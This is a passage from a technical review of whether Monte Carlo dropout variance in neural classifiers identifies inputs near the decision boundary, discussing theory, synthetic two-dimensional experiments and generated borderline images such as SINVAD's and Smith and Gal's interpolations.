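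For detecting borderline inputs, this defect may be an advantage, because a spread that persists allows inputs on a well-established boundary to keep varying.

Defenders of the Bayesian reading reply that the dropout rate should not stay fixed. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal and colleagues concede that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy", because the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which must stay large enough to fit the data. When they let the network learn its dropout rates on noisy data from a straight line, the spread fell as the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 examples, and the rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4.

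*Deep Insights* proves that the best rate falls to zero in linear regression, and the proof shows why more data should have this effect. The objective contains an entropy term, which favours a rate of 0.5 and does not grow with the data, and a penalty for the errors that dropout causes, which grows with every example and eventually dominates. In deep networks the same objective can favour a worse rate. For one network in *Deep Insights*, it favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although the network without dropout assigned a higher probability to the test data. Osband and colleagues add that learning the rate does not guarantee how quickly or how closely the result approaches exact Bayesian inference.

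A narrower reply is that the duplication lemma describes a network that departs from the Bayesian derivation, because it holds the weight decay constant fixed. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that for a fixed prior the derivation requires this constant to shrink as the training set grows. But this reply does not answer the linear example, where the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean does not depend on weight decay.

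The variational argument itself also has a problem. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found that the argument's objective is ill-defined because the approximating distribution is singular relative to the true posterior. Dropout allows each weight only two values, zero and its learned value. A smooth posterior gives any exact value a probability of zero, so the divergence between the two distributions is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation replaces the exact values with very narrow normal distributions. But *Deep Insights* acknowledges that the resulting bound becomes looser as these distributions narrow, and diverges when their width reaches zero.

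*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, makes a more modest claim. It describes the spread as disagreement caused by random masking and adds that this disagreement need not increase for unfamiliar inputs.

### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

Foong and colleagues consider a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single real-valued output, with dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs. They prove that the variance of the output across dropout masks is a convex function of the input. On any straight line between two inputs, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.

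The proof follows from the formula for s² above. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. The square of the result is zero on one side of a plane and rises quadratically on the other, so it is convex. Since s² is a sum of such squares with non-negative coefficients, it is also convex, whatever the weights, dropout rate or training method.

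The argument relies on the output weights varying independently. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) obtained a similar result for independent, normally distributed output weights. With correlated weights, the variance could rise between two groups of data.

In a classifier, the theorem applies to the logit. Suppose that two classes form separate clusters with the boundary between them. Along a line from one cluster to the other, the logit's variance at the boundary cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance of the class probability still peaks in between, the sigmoid must cause the peak. When s is small, the peak comes from the sigmoid's slope, which is greatest where the average probability is 50%. When s is larger, it also comes from the sigmoid's flattening near 0% and 100%, which compresses the variation at the ends.

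However, the sigmoid does not guarantee a peak, as two small networks with one input x show. Each has 200 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.5. Between x = −1 and x = 1, both have an average logit of 2x, so they make the same predictions with dropout off and share a boundary at x = 0.

In the overlapping network, half the units output max(0, 1 + x) and have an output weight of 0.01, while the other half output max(0, 1 − x) and have an output weight of −0.01. Near the boundary, all 200 units are active and their contributions cancel. In the split network, the two halves output max(0, 2x) and max(0, −2x), with the same output weights, so each half is active on only one side of the boundary. The formulas above give the following results.

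| x | Average logit | Standard deviation of the probability, overlapping network | Standard deviation of the probability, split network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

The logit's variance is lowest at the boundary in both networks. In the overlapping network, it is still large enough there for the sigmoid's slope to produce a peak in variability. In the split network, s is always a tenth of the average logit, the same ratio as in Osband and colleagues' linear example with 100 units, so the variability is zero on the boundary. It peaks at a logit of about 1.54 on either side, where the average probability of the more likely class is 82%. Searching for borderline inputs by dropout variance would therefore find inputs that the split network classifies with fair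 confidence and miss those on the boundary.

### Deeper networks

The convexity constraint does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that, for any continuous average output and any continuous, non-negative variance over a closed and bounded region of inputs, there is a ReLU network with two hidden layers that matches both as closely as desired. The result holds for every dropout rate between 0 and 1, provided that dropout is again not applied to the inputs.

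A deep classifier could therefore have an ideal average logit and almost any pattern of logit variance, including variance close to zero on the boundary and large far away. For such networks, there can be no guarantee that variability tracks distance without further assumptions, either about how training chooses the weights or about the data.

The result changes if dropout also acts on the inputs. Foong and colleagues show that the variance then cannot be small at both of two points whose average outputs are very different, however deep the network is. One reason is that a mask can remove every input on which the two points differ, and the network then gives the same output for both. For two photographs that differ in thousands of pixels, such a mask is so improbable that this argument alone implies only a tiny minimum variance.

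Since the theorem for two hidden layers shows only that suitable weights exist, Foong and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained regression networks of various depths on two clusters of points, measured the variance at 300 places along the line between them, and compared it with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. Extra layers did not help. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, also used two hidden layers in the networks they trained across a gap in the data, but the variance was still flat.

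Trained deep networks thus seem to have much the same limitation as shallow ones, at least on small regression problems. If this also holds for classifiers, a peak in dropout variance between two classes would again come mainly from the sigmoid. Foong and colleagues caution that in high dimensions the region between training examples may be a tiny part of the space, so the theorem may matter less for images than for data with a few variables.

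### How training affects the spread near the boundary

Whether a trained network resembles the overlapping example or the split one depends partly on the training loss. Wager and colleagues worked out what dropout adds to that loss in logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights and a sigmoid output. The usual loss for one example consists of ln(1 + e^z), where z is the logit, minus z if the example belongs to the class that the sigmoid describes. Averaging over masks leaves the label-dependent part unchanged, because the average logit stays the same. The curve ln(1 + e^z) bends upwards, so its average over masks is higher than its value at the average logit. Its curvature is p(1 − p), and a second-order approximation gives the extra loss for each example as

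½ p(1 − p) s².

Dropout training therefore penalises logit variance most where p is 0.5. The penalty for the same variance is 14 times as large on the boundary as at a logit of 4. The approximation somewhat overstates the penalty near p = 0.5 and understates it for very confident predictions, though Wager and colleagues found it accurate for most of training on a text classification task.

A model can lower this penalty by making more confident predictions, which moves training examples away from the boundary. It can also reduce s for the examples that remain uncertain. Wager and colleagues point out that a large weight adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its feature is zero. A model can therefore rely heavily on features that are active only when it is confident, much as the split network does.

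They built a simulation around this pattern, with 50 rare but informative features and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always active. In the solution they intended the model to learn, examples without any informative feature get uncertain predictions and involve only small weights, so dropout changes their logits little. On examples with an informative feature, dropout training reached 73% accuracy, while training with an ordinary penalty on squared weights reached 66%. In such a model, small variability on borderline inputs goes together with better accuracy.

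The penalty does not necessarily remove the peak at the boundary. Suppose that training reduced s near the boundary just enough to make p(1 − p)s² equal for all examples. The dropout variance, which is p(1 − p) times that quantity, would still be highest at p = 0.5 but would fall more slowly with distance. An input with a logit of 2 would have 42% of the variance of an input on the boundary, compared with 18% if s were constant. Training would have to reduce s near the boundary even more to flatten the peak or turn it into a trough.

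The same algebra describes the last layer of a deep network if the earlier layers stay fixed. If the earlier layers also train, the network can also reduce the penalty by changing its features, a case that Wager and colleagues did not analyze. The penalty applies only to training examples, so it constrains the spread for a new input near the boundary only to the extent that the input activates the same features as those examples.

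## Experiments on synthetic data with a visible boundary

Experiments can test whether a trained classifier resembles the overlapping network or the split one, and this is easiest with data that have only two features. An experimenter can run the network on every point of a fine grid, colour the plane by predicted class and see the decision boundary where the colours meet. Simple geometry then gives the distance from any point to the boundary, though most experimenters have judged it by eye. *Unified Uncertainties* (2024) gives the visible boundary as one reason for using "two moons", a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents, one per class.

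### Uncertain points along the border

Alarab, Prakoonwit and Nacer (2021), in *Illustrative Discussion of MC-Dropout in General Dataset*, aimed to determine whether Monte Carlo dropout captures model uncertainty or, as Osband objected, risk. They generated two datasets of 1,000 points, each with two classes. In the first, each class has two normally distributed clusters at the corners of a square, and the classes partly overlap. In the second, one class forms a noisy circle and the other forms a circle of half the radius inside it.

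For each dataset they trained a network with hidden layers of 100 and 81 units and a dropout rate of 0.4 after each. They then ran the network 100 times on the same 1,000 points, computed the mutual information for each point, and flagged the points that scored above 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in turn.

In the first dataset, a few points between the two classes scored above 0.6, and the lower thresholds flagged more points along the border. Some flagged points lay at the far left and right of the data, which Alarab and colleagues attributed to a lack of training examples there. In the second dataset, the flagged points followed the circular border. The researchers concluded that the method captures points on the decision boundary.

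Part of this pattern follows from the fact that mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. If the scores are in bits, a two-class network can score above 0.6 only where its average probability is between 15% and 85%, and above 0.2 only where it is between 3% and 97%. If the probability changes from nearly 0% to nearly 100% across a narrow strip of the plane, all the flagged points must lie in that strip. But the predictions for points in the strip didn't have to vary, because every run could have given the same 50%, as with input X in the earlier table. The plots are therefore more informative about the claim that predictions vary for inputs near the boundary, as they did for many of these points.

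In the second dataset, more of the flagged points belonged to the outer class. Alarab and colleagues attribute this to the outer points being spread around a wider circle, which leaves the boundary less firmly fixed on that side. Distance from the boundary alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The best possible boundary for these data is a circle about 0.76 times the outer radius, almost midway between the classes, and similar numbers of points from each class lie close to it. But nobody measured the trained network's boundary, which may have been elsewhere.

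### Three test points

Alarab and colleagues also placed three new points on the first dataset. The point (−0.5, 4), far from both the training data and the boundary, scored 0. They count this as a failure because the network was certain about a point so far from the training data. However, 0 is the right score for a measure of closeness to the boundary. The result is consistent with the converse claim, that inputs whose predictions vary are near the boundary, but it does not test the claim that predictions vary for inputs near the boundary.

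The point (−3, 0) scored 1. It lies near the boundary at the edge of the data, where few examples constrain the boundary's position. This result fits both claims but only weakly supports the converse, since predictions there might vary simply because the point is unlike the training examples.

A score of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, would mean that about half the runs gave one class a probability of almost 100% and the other half gave it almost 0%. With natural logarithms, the maximum would be 0.69. Alarab and colleagues do not state which logarithm they used or whether they rescaled the scores, so the 1 may be the top of a rescaled range.

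The point (0, −0.5) lies on the boundary between overlapping classes but scored only 0.229. Alarab and colleagues explain that the line separating the classes moves little there, so the runs nearly agree. A threshold of 0.4 would miss this point but catch (−3, 0). The low score counts against the first claim and matches the expectation that model uncertainty stays low where there is plenty of data on both sides of a boundary.

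But "nearly agree" is too strong if the scores are in bits. Runs that alternated between 23% and 77% would average 50% and give a mutual information of 0.229 bits, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Predictions at this point varied much less than at (−3, 0), but still a great deal. The point is therefore better evidence that variability doesn't measure distance to the boundary than that predictions on the boundary can be stable.

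Class overlap also limits the score. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that mutual information can only be small when the average entropy of the single runs is high. This entropy is high where classes overlap, because a well-trained network gives intermediate probabilities in every run.

A point that is variable but far from the boundary would refute the converse, and none of the three points fits that description. The flagged points at the far left and right of the data may be examples. But (−3, 0) is also on the left, and Alarab and colleagues describe it as near the boundary, so the boundary may pass close to those points too.

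The main experiments scored the networks on their own training points, where dropout training directly penalises the spread of the logit. Logits for new points in the same places might vary more. Using mutual information instead of variance matters less for the three test points, because mutual information of 0 implies a variance of 0, and 1 bit implies the maximum variance of 0.25. Hasan and colleagues avoided scoring training points by holding out 1,000 of their 10,000 two-moons points for testing, but they did not compare their scores with distance.

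### Maps of the whole plane

In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) mapped uncertainty across the whole plane, including regions with no data. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 300 units on 400 points in two well-separated clusters, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). With a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 runs, predictive entropy was high only near the boundary, a diagonal line midway between the clusters. A Gaussian process, by contrast, was also uncertain far from the data. Liu and colleagues got the same main result with up to 10,000 units, up to four hidden layers, and other activation functions and dropout rates.

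As inputs X and Y showed, high predictive entropy near the boundary is not evidence that predictions vary between runs. Elsewhere, however, the entropy is low, and the runs must agree wherever it is close to zero. Any points with strongly varying predictions must therefore have been in the band around the boundary, which supports the converse claim for this dataset.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) mapped dropout variance across the plane for a network trained on 500 two-moons points. The network had four hidden layers of 25 units and a dropout rate of about 0.2. Predictive entropy was high in a band along the boundary, but the variance did not seem to differ significantly across the plane. That is hard to reconcile with a strong peak at the boundary, but it doesn't rule out a weak one, because the colour scale ran from 0 to 0.25, the highest possible variance. A standard deviation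 of 5 percentage points is a variance of 0.0025, or 1% of that scale, and would be almost invisible.

Ulmer and Cinà also proved that, far outside any such map, the variance, predictive entropy and mutual information of a ReLU classifier converge to fixed values as one feature of an input grows without limit. The proof assumes that, under every mask, all the logits continue to depend on every feature in the outermost region. The limiting variance need not be low. If a third of the masks disagree with the rest, as in the earlier ReLU example, it is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. A map that extends only a little beyond the data can miss distant regions of high variance, so the absence of distant uncertain points in Liu and colleagues' map gives only limited support for the converse.

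Random labels produce the opposite case, in which predictions are balanced but vary little. de Jong and colleagues mapped the mutual information of a dropout network on two moons while randomizing more and more of the training labels. When all the labels were random, the mutual information fell, which they attribute to the collapse of the decision boundary. The best prediction for such data is about 50% everywhere. A network that learns this has a tiny top-two gap at every point, but its predictions should differ little between dropout runs.

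A known data generator also lets researchers check whether the disagreement between runs is informative. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, generated two-class problems in the plane from random neural networks, so they knew the true probability of each label. They scored predictions for single points and for ten points jointly. Joint predictions can distinguish situations that look identical one point at a time. A fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both give a 50% probability of heads on the first toss, but the second coin's later tosses all match its first. Inputs X and Y differ in a similar way.

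Dropout predicted the labels of single points about as well as an ordinary network. When predicting the labels of ten points together, its average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 1.35, compared with 1.37 for the ordinary network and 0.95 for a much slower method that samples from an approximate posterior. The disagreement between dropout runs therefore contained little information about which labels were likely to occur together, and so about where the true boundary might lie. The test does not show whether points whose predictions vary between runs are close to the network's own boundary.

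### Evidence from regression

A regression network has no decision boundary, but its output is similar to a classifier's logit, so regression experiments provide only indirect evidence on the question. Djupskås and colleagues, whose December 2025 study also appears under the title *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout*, sampled 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve between −1.3 and 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled from its posterior, and a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

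The 95% intervals of the first two models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout network's spread stayed nearly constant. A larger dropout network's spread also stayed nearly constant on a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the data, where the only comparison was with a Gaussian process.

The profile stayed flat when Djupskås and colleagues repeated the one-dimensional experiment from different random starting weights. Pooling the runs of several of these networks gave wider intervals in the gap, because the networks disagreed most where data were scarce. The dropout masks within a single network did not reproduce that disagreement. Djupskås and colleagues advise caution with the method but say that rejecting it fully would take more experiments.

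Dropout fails to detect unfamiliar inputs if its spread is constant, but a constant spread in the logit would be close to ideal for finding a decision boundary. The dropout variance of the predicted probability would then fall steadily as the average logit moved away from zero. The study's negative result therefore can't simply be carried over to classifiers, and it may even support using dropout variance to find borderline inputs.

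The spread is not always constant, however. Seoh (2019), in *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, and the spread grew towards both ends of the range. The curve is steep there and reaches ±64, so the result agrees with Verdoja and Kyrki's finding that the spread grows with the size of the output. A classifier whose logit showed the same pattern would resemble the split network more than the overlapping one.

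Training time also mattered. Seoh's network had almost no spread after 40 epochs, or passes through the data, and more after 400. This may help explain why Ulmer and Cinà's variance map was so flat. They trained on 500 points for at most 20 epochs in batches of 64, which is about 160 updates. The network's logits may still have been small, in which case dropping a unit would have changed them little. Alarab and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on twice as many points.

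### Measured distance and higher dimensions

None of these experiments plots dropout variance against measured distance from the boundary, although this would be easy in two dimensions. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plots a different score against this distance. Its two-moons network outputs a vector that should be (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other, so the vector's length should be 1. Halfway between those two points the length is only 0.71, and the score is based on how far the length is from 1. Scores were high close to the boundary and low farther away.

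A plot of this kind tests both claims. Low-scoring points near the boundary would contradict the first, and high-scoring points far from it would contradict the converse. But Choi and colleagues' score depends on how balanced the two classes are in a single run, so its success is not evidence that dropout variance would work as well.

Success in two dimensions is weak evidence for images, although a counterexample there is enough to refute a general claim. The three meanings of "borderline" often apply to different photographs. Between two overlapping clusters in a plane, they largely apply to the same points, so variability that tracks any one of them will seem to track all three.

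The number of input dimensions also matters. A random step of length 1 has a typical (root-mean-square) component along the shortest path to the boundary of 0.71 in the plane, but only 0.018 in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. If dropout masks act like random disturbances of the input, they would flip the prediction far more easily for a point near the boundary in the plane than for an image at the same distance from its boundary.

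## Experiments with images built to be borderline

Researchers can't plot an image classifier's decision boundary and place test points on it, as they can with two-dimensional data, so they have built images that should lie near the boundary and checked whether dropout changes the model's predictions for them. They have rotated a digit until its predicted class changed, searched for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class, and blended images of two classes. The results conflict, partly because the images differ in more than their closeness to the boundary.

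### The rotated digit

Gal and Ghahramani ran the simplest of these experiments, in which they rotated an image of the digit 1. As the digit turned, the prediction changed from 1 to 5 to 7, and the dropout runs disagreed most on the middle images. Any straight line between two images with different predicted classes crosses a decision boundary, so the last image classified as a 1 is at least as close to the boundary as it is to the next image. The series therefore gives a rough upper limit on how far the middle images are from the boundary, although nobody calculated that limit.

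The researchers plotted the logits as well as the probabilities. They applied dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.5, so each image's features were the same in every run and only their weighting varied. The classes can overlap in the middle of the series because their average logits are closer together, as they must be near a boundary. They can also overlap because each logit varies more, which an unfamiliar image might cause at any distance from the boundary.

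Unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain why the spread was widest for the middle images. The last images were turned farthest from upright, yet the network consistently classified them as 7s. But a steeply tilted 1 may look like the long stroke of a 7, so the middle images could still have been the least familiar.

### SINVAD's search for the smallest change

Kang and colleagues built borderline images in much larger numbers. Their method, SINVAD, uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder learns to compress an image into a list of numbers called a latent vector (400 numbers for the MNIST digits), and the decoder learns to turn the vector back into an image. Searching among latent vectors is more likely to find plausible images than searching among pixels, because most latent vectors near those of real digits decode to something like a digit, while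 most random arrangements of pixels look like static.

The search starts from a random test image and works as a genetic algorithm:

1. Encode the image, and create a population of variants by adding random noise to its latent vector.
2. Decode each variant and run the classifier on it.
3. Reject any variant that keeps the original image's predicted class. Score the others by how far their latent vectors lie from the original one, with smaller distances being better.
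4. Combine parts of the best vectors, add a little more noise, and repeat.

A perfect search would give a result on the decision boundary, because every latent vector closer to the original would still give the original class. A real search stops early and may overshoot the boundary. "Closest" also refers to distance between latent vectors, and a small change to a latent vector may alter many pixels.

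To check whether their method produced images near the decision boundary, Kang and colleagues generated 10,000 images and ran the classifier on them with dropout on. They scored each image by the standard deviation of its class probabilities, summed over classes. The table gives the average scores.

| Dataset, as labelled | Generated images | Ordinary test images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7456 | 0.1365 | 5.5 |
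| CIFAR-10 | 0.7853 | 0.0202 | 39 |

If an image's probability is divided between two classes, a score of 0.7456 means a standard deviation of 37 percentage points for each class. Runs that alternated between 13% and 87% would produce this score. If the probability were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the score would be only 0.58, so many runs must have given confident but conflicting predictions. On the same two-class assumption, the average MNIST test image had a standard deviation of about 7 points.

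The published formula averages over an index that must run over dropout masks, with the resulting scores then averaged over images. The paper describes the index as running over images, which would measure how varied a set of images is. A test set with ten equally common classes and confident predictions would then score about 3, because each class would have a probability near 1 for a tenth of the images and near 0 for the rest. The reported score is far lower, at 0.1365. The paper gives neither the dropout rate nor the number of masks.

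The paper is also inconsistent about its second dataset. The description of the experiments and the discussion of limitations both name MNIST and SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, and the former describes a classifier and an autoencoder for each. Only the table lists CIFAR-10, so its second row may be mislabelled. This matters because a later comparison found that SINVAD works much better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

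### What else could have raised the scores

The two groups of images differ in more than their closeness to the boundary. Unlike the ordinary test images, the generated ones had passed through a decoder, which can blur an image, and through a search that rewards any change that alters the prediction. A fair comparison would have included generated images far from the boundary. Decoding each original latent vector unchanged would show how much variability the autoencoder adds. Moving the vector as far as the search did, but in a direction that keeps the class, would show the effect of the movement itself.

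Later results from the same group suggest that the decoder's effect depends heavily on the dataset. The group passed small colour photographs in ten classes through two autoencoders and then through a classifier that was 67.4% accurate on the originals. Accuracy fell to 59.5% with a sophisticated autoencoder and to 32.6% with a simple one. On MNIST, the simple autoencoder restored most digits well enough for the classifier to recognise them. Decoding alone is therefore unlikely to explain the MNIST row of the table, but it may well explain results for photographs.

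Kang and colleagues had some evidence that the classifier processed SINVAD's images similarly to its training data. When they projected the activity of the classifier's neurons for each image onto two dimensions, SINVAD's images landed nearer to the training data than images from a pixel-by-pixel search did. But a projection can put points close together that are far apart in the full space. Paiton and colleagues give this as their reason for measuring boundaries in the input space instead.

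Using test images as the distant group is also questionable, because ordinary photographs lie very close to a decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues searched around 100 correctly classified test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. For a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, the changes needed to reach the boundary were too small to notice in all 50 directions. Fifty directions are still few in a 3,072-dimensional input space, which fits the finding by Mickisch and colleagues that random noise seldom changes a prediction.

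Part of SINVAD's result counts against the claim that predictions vary for inputs near the boundary, because ordinary photographs are also near it. If the second row does describe CIFAR-10, test photographs that probably lay within about one brightness step per pixel of the boundary had a score of 0.0202, or about 1 percentage point per class, so their predictions were almost perfectly stable. This suggests that dropout variability can entirely miss closeness in pixel space, though that is an inference from two studies that used different networks. SINVAD's images differed from ordinary photographs in being close to the boundary in latent space, having a small top-two gap, or both.

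The averages also do not show how well the score would work for a single image. An average of 0.1365 for MNIST test images could come from slight variation in all of them or from strong variation in a few. If it came from a few, those images would score as high as the generated ones. Kang and colleagues do not report how much the groups' scores overlap or how an image's score relates to any measure of distance.

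### The journal version

In the 2024 journal version, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo replaced dropout with the top-two gap as their test, although they still introduced the gap as a measure of "prediction variability". The gap is calculated from one run without dropout, so it doesn't measure variation between masks. They also replaced the second dataset with Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothing, and ImageNet-32, which has photographs from 1,000 classes, reduced to 32 pixels square.

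| Dataset | Top-two gap, generated | Top-two gap, test images | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0638 | 0.9957 | −0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1330 | 0.9186 | −0.92 |
| ImageNet-32 | 0.0423 | 0.1953 | −0.56 |

Cliff's delta compares every generated image with every test image. It is the share of pairs in which the generated image has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. Ignoring ties, the generated image had the smaller gap in 99% of pairs on MNIST, 96% on Fashion-MNIST and 78% on ImageNet-32. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 200 for ImageNet-32, where the search is slower.

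The MNIST result is strong evidence that the search produces borderline images. A gap of 0.0638 between two classes that share all the probability means a split of about 53% to 47%. The gap is harder to interpret on ImageNet-32, which has 1,000 classes. The most likely class might have 5% and the next 1%, a gap of only 0.04, even though the prediction is spread over many classes rather than balanced between two. The small gap for ordinary test images, 0.1953, suggests that the classifier's predictions were often spread out like this.

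The two versions give some support to the claim that predictions vary under dropout for inputs near the boundary, if "near" refers to the top-two gap. Digits made by the same kind of search had small gaps in the newer version and varied strongly in the earlier one. Part of the contrast with test images is arithmetic, because a probability that stays close to 100% across dropout masks cannot vary much. The generated images did not have to vary, since every run could have returned 53% and 47%. But the search changed between versions. The newer search identifies the components of the latent vector that matter most and resets others to their original values, which Kang and colleagues say made it converge much faster. The earlier images may therefore have been farther from the boundary than these gaps suggest.

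### Whether people find the images confusing

In the journal version, Kang and colleagues also tested whether people found the images borderline. They chose 100 images from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a similar dataset of handwritten letters. From each original, they made one image with SINVAD and two with methods that alter pixels directly, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack. All three lay at the network's boundary between the same two classes.

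About 300 people per dataset each rated 33 images, giving every image two marks from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled each of two classes. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the marks, so a digit rated 5 as a "7" and 1 as a "9" scores 1, and a digit rated 3 for both scores 5. Of the four versions of each image, including the original, SINVAD's was the most confusing in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters. Its scores were higher than those of the fast gradient images, which came second, but the distributions overlapped substantially. A randomly chosen SINVAD score is higher than a randomly chosen fast gradient score about 63% of the time for digits and 65% for letters, counting ties as half.

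A meaningless smudge would also get a high confusion score, because people would rate it 1 for both classes. Kang and colleagues therefore added the two ratings together. The sum averaged 6.12 for SINVAD's digits and 6.24 for real ones, while a smudge would get 2. People also took longer over SINVAD's digits, at 7.20 seconds against 6.13 for real ones. These figures suggest that the images still looked like digits. They cannot show that each image looked equally like both classes, and some real images were more confusing than anything generated from them.

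All three generated versions lay at the same boundary of the network, but people found the pixel-altered ones clearer, so the network's boundary differed from the human one. Kang and colleagues did not report dropout scores for these images, which could have answered the question that the dropout experiment left open. If dropout changed the predictions for all three versions, closeness to the network's boundary would be the likely cause. If it changed them only for SINVAD's images, human ambiguity or something else about the generated images would be more plausible.

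### Halfway between two digits

Smith and Gal ran an experiment in 2018 that separates two of these explanations. They blended pairs of MNIST test images from different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposes the digits, producing an image unlike anything in the training set. Averaging their latent vectors and decoding the result tends to produce a single digit with an intermediate shape. Both kinds of image should be hard to classify, but only the pixel blend should be unfamiliar.

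For one pair of digits, they plotted predictive entropy and mutual information along the whole path between them. They also measured both quantities at the midpoints between 3,000 random pairs. Entropy was high wherever the class was unclear, on both the pixel path and the latent path. Mutual information, which rises when the runs disagree and is closely related to the dropout variance, peaked in the middle of the pixel path but stayed roughly flat along the latent path.

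The averaged prediction was therefore uncertain in the middle of the latent path, but the runs largely agreed. Each run must have given intermediate probabilities, like input X in the earlier table. If the images were near the boundary, this is evidence against the claim that predictions vary between runs for inputs near it. Smith and Gal did not measure distance to the boundary or the top-two gap, and high entropy among ten classes can also come from a prediction spread over several of them. But the predicted class has to change somewhere on a path between two differently classified images, and mutual information showed no clear peak there.

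On the pixel path, predictions are balanced and vary between runs, as SINVAD predicted. This does not show that closeness to the boundary caused the variation, because the latent path also crossed a boundary without that variation. Both paths start from the same digits and use the same network, dropout rate and statistic, so the most obvious remaining difference is how unfamiliar the images are to the network.

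Smith and Gal extended the comparison by training an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space, decoding an image from each point in that space and measuring the classifier's uncertainty about it. Entropy was high along the borders between clusters of digits, but mutual information was low everywhere close to the data, including on those borders, so dropout variability would have missed the ambiguous digits.

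Away from the data, the map contains regions that Smith and Gal call holes, where the decoder produces nonsense but the classifier is still confident. The network classified one such image as a 2 with near certainty. Like the distant point that Alarab and colleagues tested, the holes are evidence against using dropout to detect unfamiliar images, but not against using it to measure closeness to the boundary. In other distant regions, entropy was high and mutual information was low, so the network's predictions were again spread across classes but varied little between dropout passes.

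Smith and Gal attributed the holes to dropout's poor approximation of the Bayesian posterior. They trained several dropout networks from different starting weights and pooled the networks' runs, which removed some of the holes. The pooled score measures disagreement between separately trained networks as well as between dropout masks, so it no longer describes how one network's boundary moves.

### Reconciling the two results

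SINVAD's images and Smith and Gal's latent midpoints both lay between classes, but predictions varied strongly across dropout runs for the former and little for the latter. The studies' different statistics explain very little of this conflict. With two classes, mutual information in nats is at least half the square of the summed standard deviation, apart from a small correction for the number of runs. A score of 0.7456 therefore implies at least 0.28 nats, or 0.40 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. With more classes, Toure and Stephens's second-order formula leads to the same minimum. The mutual information for SINVAD's digits was not computed, but it would have been high.

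The networks may have differed in ways that matter more. Neither paper gives the dropout rate of its digit classifier, and a higher rate or a different placement of the dropout layers could multiply the spread. But SINVAD's generated digits varied over five times as much as ordinary digits in the same network, while Smith and Gal's midpoints varied about as much as the digits at either end of the path. A difference in the overall level of variability cannot produce both patterns. A difference in how the networks' logits vary near the boundary could, as the overlapping and split networks showed.

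A more likely explanation is where the images lie in latent space. A midpoint between two encoded digits tends to stay in a region covered by the autoencoder's training, especially when the latent vector has only two numbers. SINVAD's search begins by adding noise to all 400 numbers. This noise has a total length of about 20, the same as a typical vector from the distribution that the autoencoder's training encourages. The search then shortens the change, but its score does not penalise vectors that decode to unusual images.

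How each study selected its images may also matter. Smith and Gal chose midpoints without using the classifier. SINVAD tries many variants of a digit and keeps those that change the classifier's prediction with the least movement, so it tends to find places where that classifier's boundary is unusually close to the original digit. The training data may constrain the boundary poorly in such places, which would make its position vary between dropout masks. Deliberately manipulated photographs are somewhat like SINVAD's images, and in a separate test on cats and dogs, Smith and Gal found that mutual information was higher for most of them.

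Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues provide direct evidence about high-variability images in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020). They reversed SINVAD's procedure by searching for images with high dropout uncertainty, then checking how the classifier labelled them. Their autoencoder generates an image of a requested class, such as "4", from a latent vector. The search favoured vectors that made the classifier's uncertainty high and penalised unlikely ones. The researchers collected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled differently from the requested class, and did the same with random latent vectors. A person then discarded images that looked unrealistic or did not match the requested class.

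| | Images generated to get 1,000 mismatches | Mismatches that a person accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, search for uncertainty | 3,324 | 310 |
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 663 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search for uncertainty | 3,617 | 542 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 687 |

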